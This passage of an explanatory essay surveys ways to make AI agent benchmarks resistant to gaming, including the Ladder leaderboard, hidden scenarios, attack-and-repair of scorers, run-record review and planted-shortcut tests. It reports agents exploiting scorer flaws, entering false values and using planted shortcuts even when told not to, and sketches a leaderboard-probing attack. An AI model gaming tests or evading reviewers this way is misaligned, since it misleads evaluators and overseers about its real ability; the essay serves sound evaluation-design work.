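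*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as an interaction between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates, and the Contestant can then change what the Jury sees, at a cost. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, and considers choosing pupils by the number of books at home. Parents can respond by buying books that nobody reads.

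In the model, acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant will spend anything less than 2 to get in. If each book costs 0.04 and the school wants families that originally had at least 100, it should require 149. A family with 100 books will buy 49 more for 1.96, but a family with 99 would need 50, which cost 2, and won't buy them. The school then accepts the families it wants, even though everyone knows the rule.

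The drawback is that deserving families have to buy 49 useless books. Similarly, developers of good agents would have to tune them to the benchmark just to keep their place. The Jury also needs to know the cost of gaming. Hardt and his co-authors give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule under some kinds of cost, but prove that the problem is computationally intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to rules that are only locally optimal.

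In this model, every change counts as gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) also allows for effort that the evaluator wants to encourage. In its classroom example, studying raises a student's marks on both the test and the homework, while cheating on the test or copying the homework raises only one.

The same reasoning applies to the bicycle buyer. Suppose a benchmark uses two markets with different sellers. If the developer spends a day memorising the sellers in one market, the agent gains 3 points there and none in the other. If she spends the day improving how the agent bargains, it gains 2 points in both. The table shows how much each choice adds to the overall score.

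| Weight of market A | Weight of market B | Memorise A | Memorise B | Improve bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Memorising raises the score in either market alone faster than improving the agent does. But when each market counts for between one third and two thirds of the total, improving the agent raises the total fastest, because it helps in both.

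Sometimes no weights work. If memorising added 5 points a day, the developer could match ten days of better bargaining by spending four days memorising each market, with two days left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that where this kind of substitution is impossible, a simple weighted sum of the scores is enough to encourage the desired effort. The organiser could also add a third market, so that with equal weights a day of memorising would add only 1.67 points overall, compared with 2 for a day of better bargaining.

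More markets would not help against a trick that works in all of them, such as entering €1 in the scorer's form, so the organiser has to fix the form. The model also assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into scores and that the developer knows the scoring rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who only partly understand the rule.

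### Unfamiliar rivals

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests agents that learn by trial and error in small game worlds. The agents can train as much as they like in each world, but they meet the other players only during the test, so developers can't memorise those players in advance. In one world, players eat berries and must sometimes stop to clean a river, because the berries grow poorly when it is dirty. The other players are programs that the researchers trained separately, which made it practical to create more than 80 test scenarios.

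Scenarios where the tested agents are a minority show whether they can adapt to the majority's habits, while those where they are the majority show whether their cooperation continues when a few unfamiliar agents are present. Another type of scenario uses only copies of one agent, to see what happens if everyone behaves that way. Kaplan's winning trader from the Santa Fe tournament would probably fail such a test, because it waits for others to make the first offer.

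Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse in new social situations than agents trained to maximise their own reward. They may have come to depend on partners who behaved as they did, a weakness that tests with familiar partners would not have revealed.

The main score is the average reward of the tested agents. The researchers suggest also recording how the other players fare, which would reveal an agent that does well at their expense.

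Melting Pot changes the players but keeps the world the agents trained in, so it can't show how the agents would handle new rules. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, also changed the scenarios. It tested language-model agents in settings such as haggling, a labour dispute and friends choosing a pub. Entrants submitted only a harness, not a model, so nobody could gain an advantage by paying for a stronger model (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*).

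Entrants practised on public scenarios and received feedback. The organisers then tested the final agents in scenarios the entrants had not seen, used Elo ratings to select the top five, and had those five play one another to decide the winner. The agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce a group's rules.

The final round has the same problem as the trading contests, since the winner may depend on which four other agents qualified. Entrants also knew that every hidden scenario would offer gains from cooperation. They had to work out what cooperation meant in each one, but they could assume it was worth looking for. A shopping agent in a market with fraudulent sellers can't assume that. Hidden scenarios therefore protect against memorising particular cases, but developers can still fit an agent to the type of case they expect.

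### Limited feedback

Even if the answers stay hidden, a developer can learn about them from repeated scores. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 400 lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer to each question. By a rough calculation, this combined list would score about 57% on the test, but only 50% on new questions.

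Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that resists this attack. The organiser chooses a margin, for example one percentage point, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the new score without publishing it.
2. Compare it with the participant's best published score.
3. If it is higher by more than the margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
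4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

| Submission | Actual score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 72% |

The participant cannot tell from the published scores that the second submission did better than the third. An attacker needs to detect small differences like this one.

On an ordinary leaderboard that gives precise scores, the error an attacker can create grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. For the same increase, the Ladder's upper limit on the error grows by only about a quarter. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can remove the error completely. Some of it comes from choosing the luckiest of many versions, which developers can do even if they prepare every version in advance.

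They also reran a Kaggle competition on judging photographs, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from a simulated attack.

Blum and Hardt suggest that developers may protect a leaderboard unintentionally. Developers who use the test only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last are in effect running the Ladder themselves. This could help explain why the earlier study of Kaggle competitions found so little overfitting.

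The drawback is that developers don't learn about small improvements. One version of the Ladder sets the margin from the data. If the old and new agents get different results on 20% of a benchmark's 500 tasks, that margin would be about 2 points. A developer who makes four real improvements of half a point each would see no change in the reported score until after the fourth, and perhaps not even then.

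A participant with several accounts can also get more feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder restricts only the scores, so it doesn't limit what developers can learn from the records of their agents' runs.

### New tasks and changed rules

Organisers can also replace the tasks before developers fit their agents to them. One popular method is to look for cases that the current best model gets wrong. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a version in which developers train a model, people find its mistakes, and the organisers add those cases to the data for the next model. The models then answer by majority vote.

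Suppose each model gets 10% of its data wrong. After three rounds, the error of the majority vote is on the order of 10% × 10%, or 1%, because the vote is wrong only if at least two of the three models make the same mistake. The paper proves that the error can remain at this order of magnitude no matter how many rounds follow. As new cases accumulate, later models can forget how to handle cases that earlier ones got right.

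A layered design, which treats each three-round process as one model and repeats it three times, reduces the error to the order of 0.1%, but it requires nine rounds of model building and may be hard to organise. In simulations of the simpler design on images and sentence pairs, the error also stopped falling before it reached zero, although a perfect score was possible.

Faulty answer keys make matters worse, because people searching for a model's mistakes will also find cases where the model is right and the key is wrong. These cases can come to make up a large share of the benchmark. In OpenAI's audit, more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model often failed were faulty, so an organiser who built a new coding benchmark from tasks that leading agents fail would probably collect many faulty ones.

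Shirali and colleagues studied how a benchmark helps developers build better models. To rank existing agents, organisers can simply choose recent tasks, as SWE-bench Goes Live! does, because these are less likely to be in the models' training data. The card-game contest that GPT-6 Astra won used computer-generated games, so no one could have memorised strategies for them.

New tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores from agents tested in March and September are not directly comparable. Organisers can measure the difference in difficulty by rerunning some unchanged agents on each new set, but they have to pay for those runs. Changing the rules has a similar cost, and it may only start another round of adaptation, as it did in the supply-chain game.

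### Repairing the scorer

New tasks don't protect a benchmark if an agent can still enter a false price in the form. After using BenchJack to attack ten benchmarks, Wang and colleagues added a second coding agent to repair the flaws BenchJack found. The two agents take turns attacking and repairing the benchmark until BenchJack finds no working attack or the remaining flaws require a redesign.

After one round of repairs, almost all the original attacks stopped working. BenchJack then searched for new ones. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The new attacks were still highly effective on others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

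The researchers continued with the four that had improved. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to less than 10%, and it reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These benchmarks had features such as strong separation between the agent and the scorer, and scoring by fixed rules.

Repairs fail when a benchmark's basic design relies on the agent's honesty. Suppose the organiser of the bicycle market learns that a buyer entered €1 and decides to reject any price below €100. The next buyer can enter €101. The organiser could keep adding checks, but the buyer would still control the recorded price. Taking the price from the seller's records would solve the problem but require rebuilding part of the market. Wang and colleagues found the same problem when the agent and the scorer run in the same process.

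A result of zero means this attacker found nothing. The attacking and repairing agents were both built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so they may miss the same flaws, and a stronger attacker might still succeed. Organisers should also run known correct solutions after each repair, because a stricter scorer can reject valid solutions.

### Reviewing the records

Organisers can also look for cheating after the test. A full record of a run shows which files an agent opened, which searches it made and what it submitted. Reviewing such records uncovered the leaked examples in one of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's harnesses.

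Reviewers also miss things. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which automated detectors were unreliable, including one that compared honest and dishonest runs under controlled conditions. Another study found that reviewers can see some failures only by comparing many runs. People can check difficult cases but can't read every record of a large benchmark.

The ranking can change if reviewers catch one agent's cheating more often than another's. Suppose two agents each solve 50% of the tasks honestly and cheat successfully on another 20%. If reviewers catch 90% of the first agent's cheating and 50% of the second's, the first scores 52% and the second scores 60%.

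False alarms matter too. Suppose 30 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the legitimate runs. It will flag 27 runs that involved cheating and about 49 that did not. An organiser who disqualified every flagged run without a second check would therefore disqualify more legitimate runs than fraudulent ones.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in text games and a simulated file system, such as a hidden solution, a bug in the game's code or the opponent's instructions. Software records when an agent uses one, so the method does not rely on a reviewer.

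Twelve models played 21 games under these conditions, in runs of three games. On average, they used a planted shortcut in 17% of runs, though the rate depended heavily on the type of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs. In separate experiments, most models cheated more as the games got harder, and explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

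This method gives consistent results, but it detects only the shortcuts the researchers planted. It can also be too strict because, unlike CheatBench, it counts opening the hidden solution as cheating even if the agent was only exploring its files and never used what it found. Organisers could also plant shortcuts in some runs to estimate how often their reviewers catch cheating, at least of those kinds.

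### Secrecy and openness

Several of these designs depend on keeping something secret. The case for secrecy is strong when a model can memorise the answers, as three leading models had done with parts of SWE-bench Verified. Hardt and colleagues hoped to make public rules work as well as secret ones, but accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary.

They also argue that secrecy is unreliable, because information can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. A company that can test many private versions will learn more about a hidden benchmark than a university group that enters once.

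Keeping tasks secret also hides their faults. OpenAI could find faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because it could examine the tasks and tests. SWE-bench Pro's private tasks may contain similar faults, but few people can check. An outsider who sees only the final scores can't tell whether an agent failed because it was weak or because the test was broken.

Organisers can keep part of a benchmark secret and publish the rest. The Concordia organisers published the evaluation method and practice scenarios but kept the final scenarios hidden. An organiser could also let independent auditors see the live tasks, then publish those tasks when new ones replace them. This would protect the current test and let everyone check the old one, but the public might not notice errors until after people had acted on the ranking.

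New tasks, audits and reviews cost money, and the source of funding can create a conflict of interest. An organiser that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, as Arena does, has a financial reason to avoid rules that its customers dislike, such as a strict limit on private tests. This doesn't prove that its rankings are biased, but it gives outsiders more reason to want access to its data and methods. Developers that can't afford private evaluations may also get less feedback than their competitors. Funding from public bodies or users of the rankings would reduce the conflict of interest, if they were willing to pay.

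The designs address different kinds of adaptation, so an organiser will usually need several. None prevents an agent from recognising that it is being tested.

| Design | Adaptation it makes harder | Adaptation it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced scores from varied tasks | Tuning an agent to one part of the test | Tricks that raise every score |
| Hidden rivals and scenarios | Training against known rivals or cases | Fitting an agent to the expected type of scenario |
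| The Ladder | Learning the answers from repeated scores | Choosing the luckiest version, using several accounts, learning from run records |
| New tasks or rules | Memorising answers and old strategies | Practising the same type of task, exploiting the scorer |
| Attack and repair | Exploiting flaws that the attacker finds | Exploiting other flaws, training on the test |
| Review of run records | Cheating that leaves visible signs | Well-hidden cheating, changes made by developers before the test |
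| Planted shortcuts | Using the shortcuts that the software monitors | Using any other shortcut |
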